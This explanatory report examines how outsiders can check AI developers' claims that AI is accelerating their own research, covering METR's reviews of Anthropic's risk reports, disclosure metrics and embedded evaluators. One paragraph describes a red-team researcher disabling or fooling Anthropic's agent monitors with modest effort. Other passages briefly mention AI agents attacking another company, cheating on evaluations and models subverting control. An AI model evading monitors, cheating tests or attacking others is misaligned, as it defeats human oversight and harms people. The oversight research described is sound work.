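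To estimate the actual figure, they compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. Studies at the time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. If AI now makes them four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff reported, the gain is about 9% per point, well below the 15% threshold. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and that total research output rises by less than people's own productivity because people are only one of the inputs. Both would lower the figure further. Todd cites an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research that the true productivity gain was closer to 1.6 times, or only about 3% per point.

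The conclusion is less secure than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests. If algorithmic efficiency grows 10x a year, the highest estimate the paper collects, and research inputs still triple, the threshold falls to about 7%. The fourfold gain would then be enough, though Greenblatt's figure still would not. The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and according to the paper the return was probably rising. METR (2026), a short note that two of the paper's authors wrote about the research, calls the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. It says that the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress is the most uncertain part, and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Cunningham, the paper's lead author, works at METR, so the paper and METR's inspections are not entirely independent.

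An acceleration could also be temporary, with a developer's pace doubling for some months and then falling back. AI may be very good at improving some parts of training and no help with others. If two necessary processes each use half of the compute, and AI cuts the first one's use to almost nothing, the whole becomes at most twice as efficient, by Amdahl's law again. Some parts are also close to a natural limit. If software already uses a processor at 50% efficiency, nobody can improve it more than twofold. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare AI agents to robots helping to pick apples, in response to observers who think agents are so far taking only the low-hanging fruit. An auditor would want to know which kinds of improvement AI was producing and how much room each had left.

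### Anthropic's finding in September 2026

Anthropic had to make this conversion each time it released a major model. In July, it found that Opus 5 did not cross its threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI, and noted that the model's research abilities were comparable to those of Mythos 5. On 22 September, it reached a similar conclusion about Opus 5.5. The model's *System Card* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own measurements did not show AI doubling the speed of development for a sustained period. It adds that Opus 5.5 is at or slightly above the level of Mythos 5.1 in AI research and remains far from replacing the company's research scientists and engineers.

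This finding could be correct because progress had not doubled, because it had doubled too recently to count as sustained, or because it had doubled for reasons other than AI. The difference matters for the next model, since a recent doubling could become sustained within months, while one due to a large purchase of processors might never meet the trigger. Anthropic's best estimate of the speedup a month earlier had been just under two, so modest changes in the baseline or in the assumed effect of compute could have produced the opposite finding. In the illustrative model, with output up fourfold, increasing *a* from 0.7 to 0.85 raises the result from 1.8 to 2.1.

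Anthropic also reports that external testing was consistent with its determination. METR (2026), which tested Opus 5.5 before release, asked whether using the model would now dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing it. These questions closely match the trigger. METR had API access to the model for ten business days and tested it on five tasks, including a restricted version of the NanoGPT speedrun and a set of rated conceptual arguments.

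Such tasks provide evidence on the first question but much weaker evidence on the second, which depends on how Anthropic's staff had been working. METR called the evaluation preliminary and said it was not meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. METR drafted its summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final version. The external result therefore gives some support to Anthropic's view of what the model can do, but it isn't an independent measurement of how fast the company was progressing.

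The September finding was about what Anthropic's measures already showed, but the company's November announcement that it had met the trigger was based on expectations of future models. To check that announcement, an outsider would have to apply the same conversion to models that nobody outside the company could test, and to a baseline extended into the future.

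## METR's outside review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report

Before METR tried to measure Anthropic's overall pace, it checked a simpler finding about a publicly available model. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), the first under the company's rewritten policy, rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as very low. METR agreed with the rating but thought Anthropic's evidence did not support it.

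Anthropic based its argument on the abilities of Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model. Opus 4.6 could not yet do the job of an entry-level researcher, so it was a long way from automating all of the company's AI research. Anthropic used AI research as an early indicator for other fields because it understands AI research best. If Opus 4.6 couldn't automate AI research, it presumably couldn't automate research on weapons or energy either.

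### Tests that could no longer rule the model out

Anthropic cited three sets of tests. Opus 4.6 solved an average of 21.24 of the 45 hard problems in SWE-bench Verified, a public collection of software tasks. It scored at or near the top of the scale on most tasks in an internal suite in which models improve machine-learning code and train small models. It scored 0.613 on a second internal suite, which includes scaled-down versions of projects Anthropic's researchers had worked on. Anthropic had meant to use scores below 0.6 to rule out that a model was equivalent to an entry-level researcher.

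The suite's designer had chosen 0.6 by judgement, so a score just above it doesn't show that Opus 4.6 could do the job, but the test no longer supported the claim that it couldn't. The first internal suite was little help either, because a model at the top of a scale could be slightly or far beyond it. Anthropic acknowledged that its claim was getting harder to demonstrate with concrete evaluations. It also thought the model might be getting close to matching entry-level staff on well-defined tasks with clear success criteria.

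That left two other kinds of evidence. Anthropic tracks how quickly its models improve, for example by asking how much more computing power the previous model would have needed to match the new one. It estimated, with low confidence, that progress had been fairly steady for about a year. It also surveyed 16 of its technical staff. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR considered the survey the primary evidence for Anthropic's finding.

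### The staff survey

The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffolding and tools. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 staff believed the model met the threshold, which it defined as a probability above 50%. Staff said the model couldn't manage week-long, ambiguous tasks alone and didn't know enough about the organisation to set priorities.

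Anthropic gave METR the list of questions, and METR found that the lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who thought the chance was 1% and one who thought it was 49% would have chosen the same answer. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, Anthropic could still have reported that nobody thought the model met the threshold. The answer options suit a 50% threshold, but Anthropic was using the responses to support a claim that the risk was very low, so METR recommended adding an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)" or letting people enter any percentage.

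The wording may also have encouraged low answers. The survey's title mentioned "ASL 4", Anthropic's label for a higher level of safeguards, and its opening line described the survey as one of the main inputs on whether to rule that level in or out. The key question was in a table of capabilities that a replacement researcher would have and "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought the title and opening could make staff somewhat more likely to rule the level out, and that the table's heading could anchor them towards understating what the model could do. It did not think that stating the survey's purpose was inappropriate.

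Five of the 16 initially gave an answer higher than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them by direct message and concluded that they had been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. METR worried that employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. METR saw only summaries of the exchanges, found no reason to suspect strong pressure, and classed the issue as minor.

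The follow-up could have biased the result even without any pressure. Anthropic contacted only the people whose answers implied more risk, so it could correct misunderstandings in only one direction. If one of the other eleven had imagined a harder threshold than the survey meant, and had given a lower answer as a result, nobody would have found out.

One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", but its report still counted them among those who thought the model fell short. METR proposed a more accurate description, which said that fifteen people put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one did not directly answer. The correction barely changes the total, but it shows that an inspector can add information the developer has not published. Anthropic had disclosed the five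 higher answers in the model's system card, but METR learned about the missing answer only in private correspondence.

METR also thought 16 people was a small sample, but considered this a minor issue. It was more concerned about whether respondents could judge the matter, since it had found in its own productivity trials that skilled people can badly misjudge AI's effect on their work. Survey respondents had the harder task of forecasting how much better the model could become with three months of improvements to its tools. METR was especially sceptical of such forecasts from people who had spent little time with the model. It recommended that Anthropic describe what access respondents had and for how long.

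### What METR saw, and on what terms

The review began on 6 March, when Anthropic gave a small METR team a non-public supplement to the report. The supplement contained an internal review of the report, some results of Anthropic's monitoring for signs of acceleration, the survey questions, and details of the follow-up. The team could question Anthropic staff in a shared Slack channel. In correspondence, METR also received an analysis of how staff used the model, scores on a capabilities index, and examples of the model's mistakes.

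METR had recently reviewed another Anthropic document, on the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage the work of organisations using it. Anthropic had shared an unredacted version with METR for that earlier review, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). METR reused some of the material from it in the new review, including Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions.

This is inspected evidence, and Anthropic had already summarised some of it. METR found that the public description of the survey and the monitoring generally matched what it received. It could not audit the monitoring from the raw data or read the five follow-up conversations. METR considered the additional information meaningful evidence that the risk was lower, but not enough to establish that it was very low.

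METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March, a draft on 14 April, and two finished versions on 27 April. A mutual nondisclosure agreement let Anthropic review both finished versions before publication, mainly to redact sensitive information. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR could have told readers if it had. Anthropic also had a general right to veto publication because the two organizations were still piloting the process. METR said it wanted to remove that right from future arrangements.

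Anthropic let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so outsiders would probably have noticed if the review had never been published. A veto can still influence a reviewer who expects the developer to use it, and readers cannot see whether it did. But METR published a finding that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, which suggests that the veto did not prevent serious criticism.

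### A conclusion that rested on other evidence

METR agreed with Anthropic that there was very little risk that Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research in some field. But it found the evidence in Anthropic's report "inadequate to establish this", and wrote that it would likely have disagreed with the conclusion if it had to rely on that evidence alone.

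Two outside sources of evidence were decisive. METR had done its own evaluation of Opus 4.6, including an estimate of the model's time horizon. The model had also been publicly available for months without any credible report that it had substantially automated a risk-relevant field of science. METR's ratings of Anthropic's main claims show where it thought the argument was weak.

| Anthropic's claim | METR's rating of the reasoning | Does METR agree? |
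|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not at, or very close to, full automation of research in key fields | Significant issues | Yes |
| This is sufficient to consider the risk from automated research low for now | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from this model or a weaker one automating research is very low | Significant issues | Yes |
| The risk would also be very low if every developer had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Yes |

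METR accepted the claim about the model and the claim about the risk, but was unsure whether the first was enough to establish the second. One problem was Anthropic's use of AI research as an early indicator for other fields. METR thought this was probably right, but wanted an explicit argument, ideally with evidence comparing how close AI was to automating each field. It did not look deeply into the question because it lacks expertise in areas such as biological weapons and cybersecurity.

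METR's ratings also depend on outside evidence. It defines a significant issue as one that adds meaningful uncertainty without affecting the report's key conclusion, and a critical issue as one severe enough that METR significantly disagrees with that conclusion. It found no critical issues, but said that without the outside evidence it would have asked for much more information, and would have rated some issues critical if Anthropic had not provided enough. So the absence of critical issues doesn't mean that Anthropic's own case was close to sufficient.

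Anthropic could have decided this capability trigger largely on tests if they had still distinguished Opus 4.6 from an entry-level researcher. Because they no longer did, Anthropic relied mainly on staff opinion, which outsiders could inspect but not reproduce. Outsiders did have access to the model, and their evidence about its capabilities supported Anthropic's conclusion better than Anthropic's published case did.

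The lack of credible reports from public use is fairly good evidence against full automation. Many capable people had access to Opus 4.6, and if it could have replaced a whole research team, some of them would probably have noticed and said so. But when METR finished its review, the record of public use covered less than three months. The lack of reports is also much weaker evidence against acceleration, because a company whose research had become somewhat faster might have kept quiet about it or not known how much of the gain came from the model.

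### Acceleration short of full automation

METR objected that Anthropic could be right about automation and still miss the danger. It gave the example of AI systems that do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people choose the overall direction. Such systems would not have fully automated research, but they could massively speed up progress and cause the harms Anthropic was worried about.

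Anthropic's threshold already covered dramatic acceleration as well as automation, and the company judged in the same report that its models did not meet it. But most of its evidence was about whether the models could replace an entry-level researcher. The evidence most relevant to acceleration was the low-confidence estimate that progress had been steady.

Survey respondents also estimated that Opus 4.6 had raised their productivity by between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100%, or a doubling. Anthropic described this as more modest than the results of earlier surveys that focused on heavy users. It was still a reason to look at acceleration more closely, although doubling personal productivity would not double the rate of AI progress. METR recommended tracking indicators that might give earlier warning, such as algorithmic efficiency and spending on research inputs.

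### Anthropic's response

METR published both versions of its review in May. The original assesses Anthropic's report as it stood on 27 April, and the updated version accounts for two changes METR expected Anthropic to make. Anthropic would explain that one respondent had never directly answered the key question, and would add the word "modest" to its description of the tool improvements, as in the survey itself. METR dropped the two corresponding objections from the updated version but kept its criticisms of the answer options, the follow-up and the neglect of acceleration.

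METR recommends that readers use the original. It had also published two versions of its sabotage review, one of Anthropic's February text and one of a revised text received on 3 March (METR (2026)). Publishing both versions is useful when a developer sees criticism before the public does. If METR had released only the updated review, which assessed a corrected account of the survey, readers might never have learned that Anthropic had miscounted an answer.

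On 29 April, two days after METR delivered the finished versions, Anthropic changed its policy to let its Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the choice of reviewers. The trust is a body of outside trustees that helps choose the company's directors. Anthropic doesn't give METR's criticism as a reason for the change in its change log, and the timing alone doesn't show that it was one.

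### Stronger models and less public evidence

METR's verdict covered only Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models, and a footnote excluded Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had already announced Mythos Preview in April, so when the review came out, it did not cover the company's strongest known model.

METR had some evidence of its own about Mythos Preview from a test before the model's release. *METR*, an online profile of the organisation, reports that the model rediscovered four of five key insights on an unpublished machine-learning task, while Opus 4.6 found two. METR estimated that an experienced research engineer would need several days to a week to come up with, implement and test these insights. But the model judged the quality of ideas poorly, tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions. METR could therefore still point to weaknesses, but the gap that had supported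 its conclusion about Opus 4.6 was narrowing.

Anthropic's next full risk report came out in August and covered events up to 15 July. It included Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable model called Model 2, which Anthropic was using internally and did not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). According to a report carried by the investment platform Webull, Anthropic now rated the risk from automated research as low, up from very low in February. This time Anthropic addressed acceleration directly and found that the speedup was still below a factor of two. It was less confident in its assessment than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate.

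thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's capabilities index, which he equates to about a month of progress. But on a test of substituting for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. He suspects that the index understates the model's abilities, perhaps because Anthropic built it for internal tasks. Because Model 2 was unreleased, outsiders needed Anthropic's help to test this.

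The Long-Term Benefit Trust did not ask for an outside review of the August report. METR reviewed the section on automated research anyway and thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold. In the spring, METR had mostly disagreed with Anthropic about how well it had supported its finding, but now METR disagreed with the finding itself.

By then METR could no longer rely on the same evidence. Model 2 had no public track record because the public had never used it, and METR's time-horizon tests were becoming too easy to set an upper limit on what the strongest models could do. The problem was even greater in METR's November assessment, which relied on scores that Anthropic supplied for Model 2 and two later internal models, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic also supplied historical data on algorithmic efficiency and its spending on AI agents, the kinds of records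 that METR had, in the spring, recommended tracking.

The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7 times the earlier rate. According to Infobae, METR estimated 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and said its figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased internal models. The difference is small compared with the interval, so the internal models' scores don't prove that the lower figure was wrong. METR judged more broadly that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, but it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that members of METR's team disagreed about some points.

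METR also listed reasons why the index might mislead. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more exceptional than it was. The staff survey had different weaknesses, but in both cases an outsider depended on the developer for the central measurement.

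### More access and more redactions

Outside access to Anthropic grew a lot during 2026. In its June progress report, METR (2026) describes a researcher who spent weeks inside the company testing the software that monitors its AI agents for severe misbehaviour. Acting in place of an AI model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR thought current models would find this very hard, because the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. The work shows that an outsider with internal access can produce evidence as well as inspect documents, although it was not about research automation.

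In October Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems broadly comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish the resulting assessments without prior approval. Anthropic has limited rights to redact material such as customer data, privileged information and some details of model architecture.

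The November assessment came out three weeks later, but it was a separate project in which Anthropic had broader rights to redact. METR submitted about 100 pages, which Anthropic redacted heavily. In the statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check, but defended them partly on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive.

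In the spring, Anthropic could have blocked METR's review entirely, but it removed nothing, and readers could follow almost every step of the argument. In November, METR had seen far more, but readers could follow much less of its reasoning. How much the public can check can depend less on how broad the developer's formal right to withhold material is than on whether the developer uses that right on the key evidence.

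Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that from her reading of the redacted assessment and Anthropic's policy, the company appeared to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold, as quoted by thezvi. Five days after the assessment, Anthropic announced that it had met the trigger.

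## What each trigger needs disclosed, and what is required now

In the spring, METR found the miscounted survey answer because Anthropic chose to share its questionnaire and explain its follow-up, though its policy required neither. Outsiders can check a trigger without relying on a developer's goodwill only if someone decides beforehand which documents and figures they will get. For a capability trigger, they mostly need enough detail to interpret or repeat a test. A usage trigger has no test to repeat, so most of the evidence comes from the developer's disclosures.

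### Disclosures for a capability trigger

To check a verdict on a capability trigger, an outsider needs to know the exact model version, the terms of access, how much effort went into elicitation, the task results, the rule linking those results to the trigger, and whether the company uses a stronger model internally.

The version matters because one product name can cover several models. A developer may test an early checkpoint (a copy saved partway through training) and then train the model further before its staff start using it. Readers who don't know this will apply the verdict to a more capable model than the one tested.

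Disclosing the terms of an evaluator's access helps keep readers from mistaking a limit on the testing for a finding about the model. "External testing" could mean ten days with the public interface, or months with the model's full reasoning and no refusals. The disclosure should also name who had to approve the evaluator's text, because otherwise readers can't tell whether the evaluator left something out.

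Without a record of elicitation, a reader can mistake a badly run test for a weak model. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It thought the risk of having substantially underestimated its models was low, but someone who saw only the scores could not have known that they might be too low. A useful record would include the scaffold, the reasoning setting, the budget, the number of attempts, and whether scores were still rising when testing stopped.

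Outsiders need results for each task, because an average hides which abilities are missing. Suppose two models each complete 80% of a set of research tasks. One fails at random, while the other fails every task that involves choosing what to study. The second is probably much further from replacing a research staff. The results should also show how the evaluator treated cheating, which greatly changed GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), a paper written mostly at GovAI, expects companies to share strong results for marketing and recruitment but warns that they may omit weak ones.

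A developer should also say before testing which results would meet the trigger, which would rule it out, and which would leave the question open. Otherwise it can decide what a score means after seeing it. Anthropic stopped specifying its evaluations in advance in October 2024, saying that fixed tests could miss emerging risks or be too conservative, and that its most accurate tests changed often. Those are good reasons to revise a rule between models, but a developer can still write down its rule for a single round of testing and explain any departure from it.

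Finally, developers need to give notice of stronger internal models, because an accurate verdict can become misleading without it. Anthropic's version of this rule requires it to publish an analysis of an internal model within 30 days of determining that the model could pose research or misalignment risks that significantly exceed those it has already analysed in public. The 30 days start only once Anthropic makes that determination, so a slow or mistaken assessment delays the notice. A simpler rule would require the developer to report that a stronger model exists, when staff began using it, and how it scored on the same tests.

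### Disclosures for a usage trigger

For a usage trigger, the developer has to fix its metrics and baseline in advance and keep its definitions constant. It also has to publish its sampling rules, give an auditor access to the underlying records, provide compute and headcount figures, report on a schedule, and log every change of method.

Fixing the baseline in advance matters most, because nobody can observe it. Two plausible baselines can lead to opposite conclusions from the same results, so a developer that picks one after seeing its results can reach the answer that suits it, even in good faith. Medical researchers register a trial's main outcome before the trial begins for much the same reason. A developer that doesn't want to publish its baseline could give a dated copy to an auditor.

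Constant definitions keep a change in counting from being mistaken for a change in research. For example, AI's reported share of code can rise just because a company starts counting experimental scripts. When a change in the work requires a new definition, the company can report one period under both the old and new definitions to show how much of the difference comes from the new definition.

Sampling rules do the same for the choice of people and records. A survey of heavy AI users will give a different answer from a survey of all researchers, and a company can switch from one to the other without changing its questions. Readers also need to know how many people declined to answer. For AI-generated work, Chan and colleagues suggest taking random subsets of code changes, data analyses and training logs.

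An auditor needs the underlying records because summaries contain mistakes, but access to the records may not be enough. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three outside researchers had six days on site in total to investigate OpenAI after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. The researchers had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that these agents' outputs were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. An audit of a year's research would involve far more records, and the auditor would need enough time to check samples by hand.

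Compute and headcount figures help an auditor avoid crediting AI with progress that came from hiring people or adding processors. The auditor also needs compute broken down by use. Chan and colleagues suggest comparing the compute a company uses to run models for its own staff with the compute it uses to serve customers. If both grow together, the company may simply be getting bigger, but if internal use grows much faster, automation is a more likely explanation.

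A reporting schedule stops a company from choosing to report only when its figures are favorable. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months, covering its models and activities up to a date no more than 30 days before publication. At the longest interval, the information in the latest report could be about seven months old just before the next one appears. At double the baseline rate, fourteen months' worth of ordinary progress would happen in that time. Anthropic's system cards and its updates on individual models provide some information between reports.

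The log of method changes lets readers compare one report with the next. Anthropic keeps a log of changes to its policy, which is how outsiders know that the research threshold has had three wordings in 2026. The policy doesn't require a similar log for the measurements Anthropic uses to apply the threshold.

### GovAI's 14 metrics and who should see them

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking research automation and rate how sensitive each would be for a company. Four mainly measure oversight, meaning how well people understand and control the research, and relate only indirectly to either kind of trigger. In the table, Chan and colleagues are the source of the recommendations for confidential reporting to government. The rest of the last column is inferred from their sensitivity ratings.

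| Metric | Mainly bears on | Sensitivity | Suitable audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scores on AI research tests | Capability | Low | Public |
| 2. Comparisons of AI, people and mixed teams | Capability | Low to moderate | Public |
| 3. Tests of whether oversight catches sabotage | Oversight | Low to moderate | Public totals; auditor for details |
| 4. Tests for misaligned behaviour | Oversight | Low to moderate | Public |
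| 5. Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given score | Usage | Low to moderate | Public |
| 6. Staff surveys on AI use and productivity | Usage | Low | Public |
| 7. AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Usage and oversight | High | Government, in confidence |
| 8. How researchers spend their time | Usage | Low to moderate | Public totals; auditor for details |
| 9. Defects in AI-generated work | Oversight | Moderate to high | Auditor |
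| 10. Attempts by AI systems to subvert research | Oversight | Moderate to high | Government, in confidence |
| 11. Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Usage | Moderate to high | Auditor |
| 12. Compute used for each activity | Usage | High | Government, in confidence |
| 13. Compute's share of research spending | Usage | Moderate | Government, in confidence |
| 14. What AI systems may do without human approval | Usage and oversight | Moderate to high | Public summary; auditor for details |

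Chan and colleagues think outsiders could start by using public sources to estimate two of these metrics. LinkedIn profiles can help with the number of researchers, and spending figures with the distribution of compute. Compute is therefore one of the few metrics that outsiders can partly estimate, even though it is also one of the most sensitive. But spending figures don't show in any detail what a company uses its processors for, and it would help an auditor most to know the share going to internal research agents.

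They also suggest that governments could collect the confidential metrics as industry-wide aggregates. This would protect individual companies and show whether the industry as a whole was automating its research. But it wouldn't help anyone check a trigger, because each trigger is about one developer. If three companies devoted 5%, 5% and 20% of their compute to internal agents, the 10% average wouldn't show that one company was far ahead. To check a trigger, a government would need each company's figures, even if it published only the average.

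Some of the metrics are hard to interpret on their own. Compute's share of spending rises when AI replaces researchers, but also when a company trains a larger model or chips become more expensive. Headcount may grow as research becomes more automated, because people are more valuable while they do the few tasks that AI can't. Chan and colleagues warn that automating the last human task, such as choosing the research direction, could speed up research dramatically while barely changing the metrics.

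### Trade secrets, privacy and cost

The main objection to disclosure is that the most informative facts are often the most valuable to competitors. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, which carries a Reuters report, says this overlap has led to disputes and redactions. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic regards details of training and computing power as trade secrets and thinks other information would help malicious actors. Disclosure about research automation could also speed up the whole field, because other companies may copy the method if a company publishes how it doubled its pace.

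This is a strong argument against publishing methods, but a much weaker one against publishing the rate of progress, the range of uncertainty, and the definitions behind them. A statement that compute grew threefold doesn't reveal how much compute a company has or how it trains its models. If even the growth rate is too sensitive to publish, an auditor can see it and publish a conclusion. The public must still trust the auditor, and the arrangement works only if the auditor can say when a redaction removed something that mattered.

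Chan and colleagues describe software that would measure how researchers spend their time by using AI to classify the activity on their screens, and they acknowledge that staff may object. Publishing salaries or individual performance could also cause resentment. Publishing only medians for large groups would avoid most of this, though the median for a team of four may still reveal information about an individual. Anthropic already plans to collect and centralise logs of all critical AI development activity and have AI search them for security threats and concerning behaviour by insiders, so the records may exist whether or not anyone uses them to measure research speed. Staff could still reasonably object to an employer reusing security logs to judge their productivity, and a rule against that would be worth having.

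An outside body could make surveys more private and more reliable. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies contract outside organisations to collect data with standard methods. In its survey about Opus 4.6, Anthropic contacted the people who gave alarming answers. An employer could not do this if staff sent their answers to an auditor.

Cost is a good reason to start with the cheaper metrics. Controlled trials are expensive, and finding defects in AI-generated work requires systems that most companies would have to build. But companies already keep staff records, track research spending for budgets and taxes, and monitor their processors closely, so the figures an auditor needs to separate AI's contribution from ordinary growth are among the cheapest to produce. The main expense is the auditor's time. Anthropic's policy suggests limiting the burden by letting one analysis cover several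 models and by sparing smaller developers.

Companies could also report falsely. Chan and colleagues note that a company might understate its automation for fear of government intervention. Reporting confidentially to a government does not remove that motive and may strengthen it, so someone independent still has to check the figures.

### When Anthropic has to accept a review

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy requires a full external review only when a risk report covers a model that Anthropic itself concludes has crossed the research threshold, and the report's public version leaves out so much that readers could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with Anthropic's conclusions. The chief executive, the officer responsible for the policy, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can decide that the public version leaves out that much.

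The first condition requires a review only if Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed the threshold, which is the conclusion the review should test. A reviewer may correct Anthropic if that conclusion is wrong. But if Anthropic wrongly concludes that no model has crossed the threshold, the policy requires no review, and this mistake is more dangerous because it delays stronger safeguards. METR's review of the August report, which questioned Anthropic's finding, was therefore voluntary.

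Anthropic could fix this by requiring a review whenever its range of estimates includes the threshold. The August report would have met that condition, since Anthropic considered a speedup of more than 2x plausible.

Read literally, the policy may not have required a review even after Anthropic announced in November that it had met the trigger. The policy applies the first condition to individual models, while the announcement was about the direction of Anthropic's research. Anthropic may not have intended this result, and could remove the ambiguity with a small change to the wording.

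Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request a review regardless of what Anthropic concludes. This is an improvement because it gives the decision to a body other than the company's management. But the trust has to choose to use the power, and in August it did not. It can also ask for a private review, which would inform the trust but give the public nothing to check.

The terms of a compulsory review are fairly strong. Reviewers see every section, redacted only where legally necessary, although Anthropic may divide the sections among several reviewers. They can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. They have 30 days to comment on the evidence and reasoning, on whether the redactions in the public version were justified, and on whether those redactions affected any disagreement.

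But in the policy, Anthropic promises reviewers the report, not the records behind it. It says only that it expects to spend some time answering follow-up questions. With only that access, a reviewer could find a gap in the argument, but would struggle to notice a survey answer in the wrong column or try a different baseline. The required review is therefore much weaker than METR's autumn assessment, which Anthropic allowed voluntarily.

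At least 200 Anthropic employees must receive the unredacted report, and staff can anonymously report suspected breaches of the policy. About once a year, the company commissions an outside review of whether it followed its own procedures, but the review doesn't assess whether the company's conclusions were right. GovAI considers the risk reports valuable for transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

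### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

On 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Anthropic's first team, the six METR employees with staff-like access, was in place by 15 October. CNA reports that METR may dispute Anthropic's redactions in public without revealing what they cover.

METR has the highest of three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at the lowest level and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report. Readers therefore learn little from an announcement that a company has "embedded evaluators" unless it also gives their level.

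Clubic reports that METR's embedded team works separately from its METR colleagues, so those on other Anthropic projects can't see its work. Anthropic withholds its models' architecture because the evaluators might also work for other companies. Both precautions help protect secrets, but separating the team may stop METR from combining what the team learns with METR's other work on research acceleration.

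Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators place examiners inside large banks, though it admits the parallel isn't perfect. Unlike banks, Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. Reuters reported that both companies sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, although Anthropic later became more open in the negotiations.

OpenAI announced its first agreements on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose METR and three other organisations that study AI models, and their announcements described work still to come:

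- A team of six from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that keep them or their successors under control, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- Transluce has agreed to a six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception, which it describes in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
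- METR will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

None of these projects is about how much AI has sped up OpenAI's research. Depending on the project, assessors may receive model checkpoints, source code, training data, documentation and time with researchers. That would be a good start for checking a capability trigger. OpenAI's list doesn't include headcounts, the division of compute or a baseline rate of progress, which someone would need to check the company's Critical usage trigger.

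The terms have also drawn criticism. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo Research for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and can choose which staff Apollo's assessors speak to. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's work would be narrower than METR had proposed in October. Apollo secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limitations of its work, so readers should at least be able to see how far its conclusions reach. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. OpenAI says the arrangement supports its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes independent assessment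 of safety controls.

### State laws and the EU code

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, directly covers developers' internal use of their own models. A large developer must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from that use. It must also send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets. The developer has to describe how it uses third parties to assess risk, but the act doesn't require an audit or give outside evaluators a right of access. It can redact trade secrets from published documents if it describes and justifies the redactions and keeps the full text for five years.

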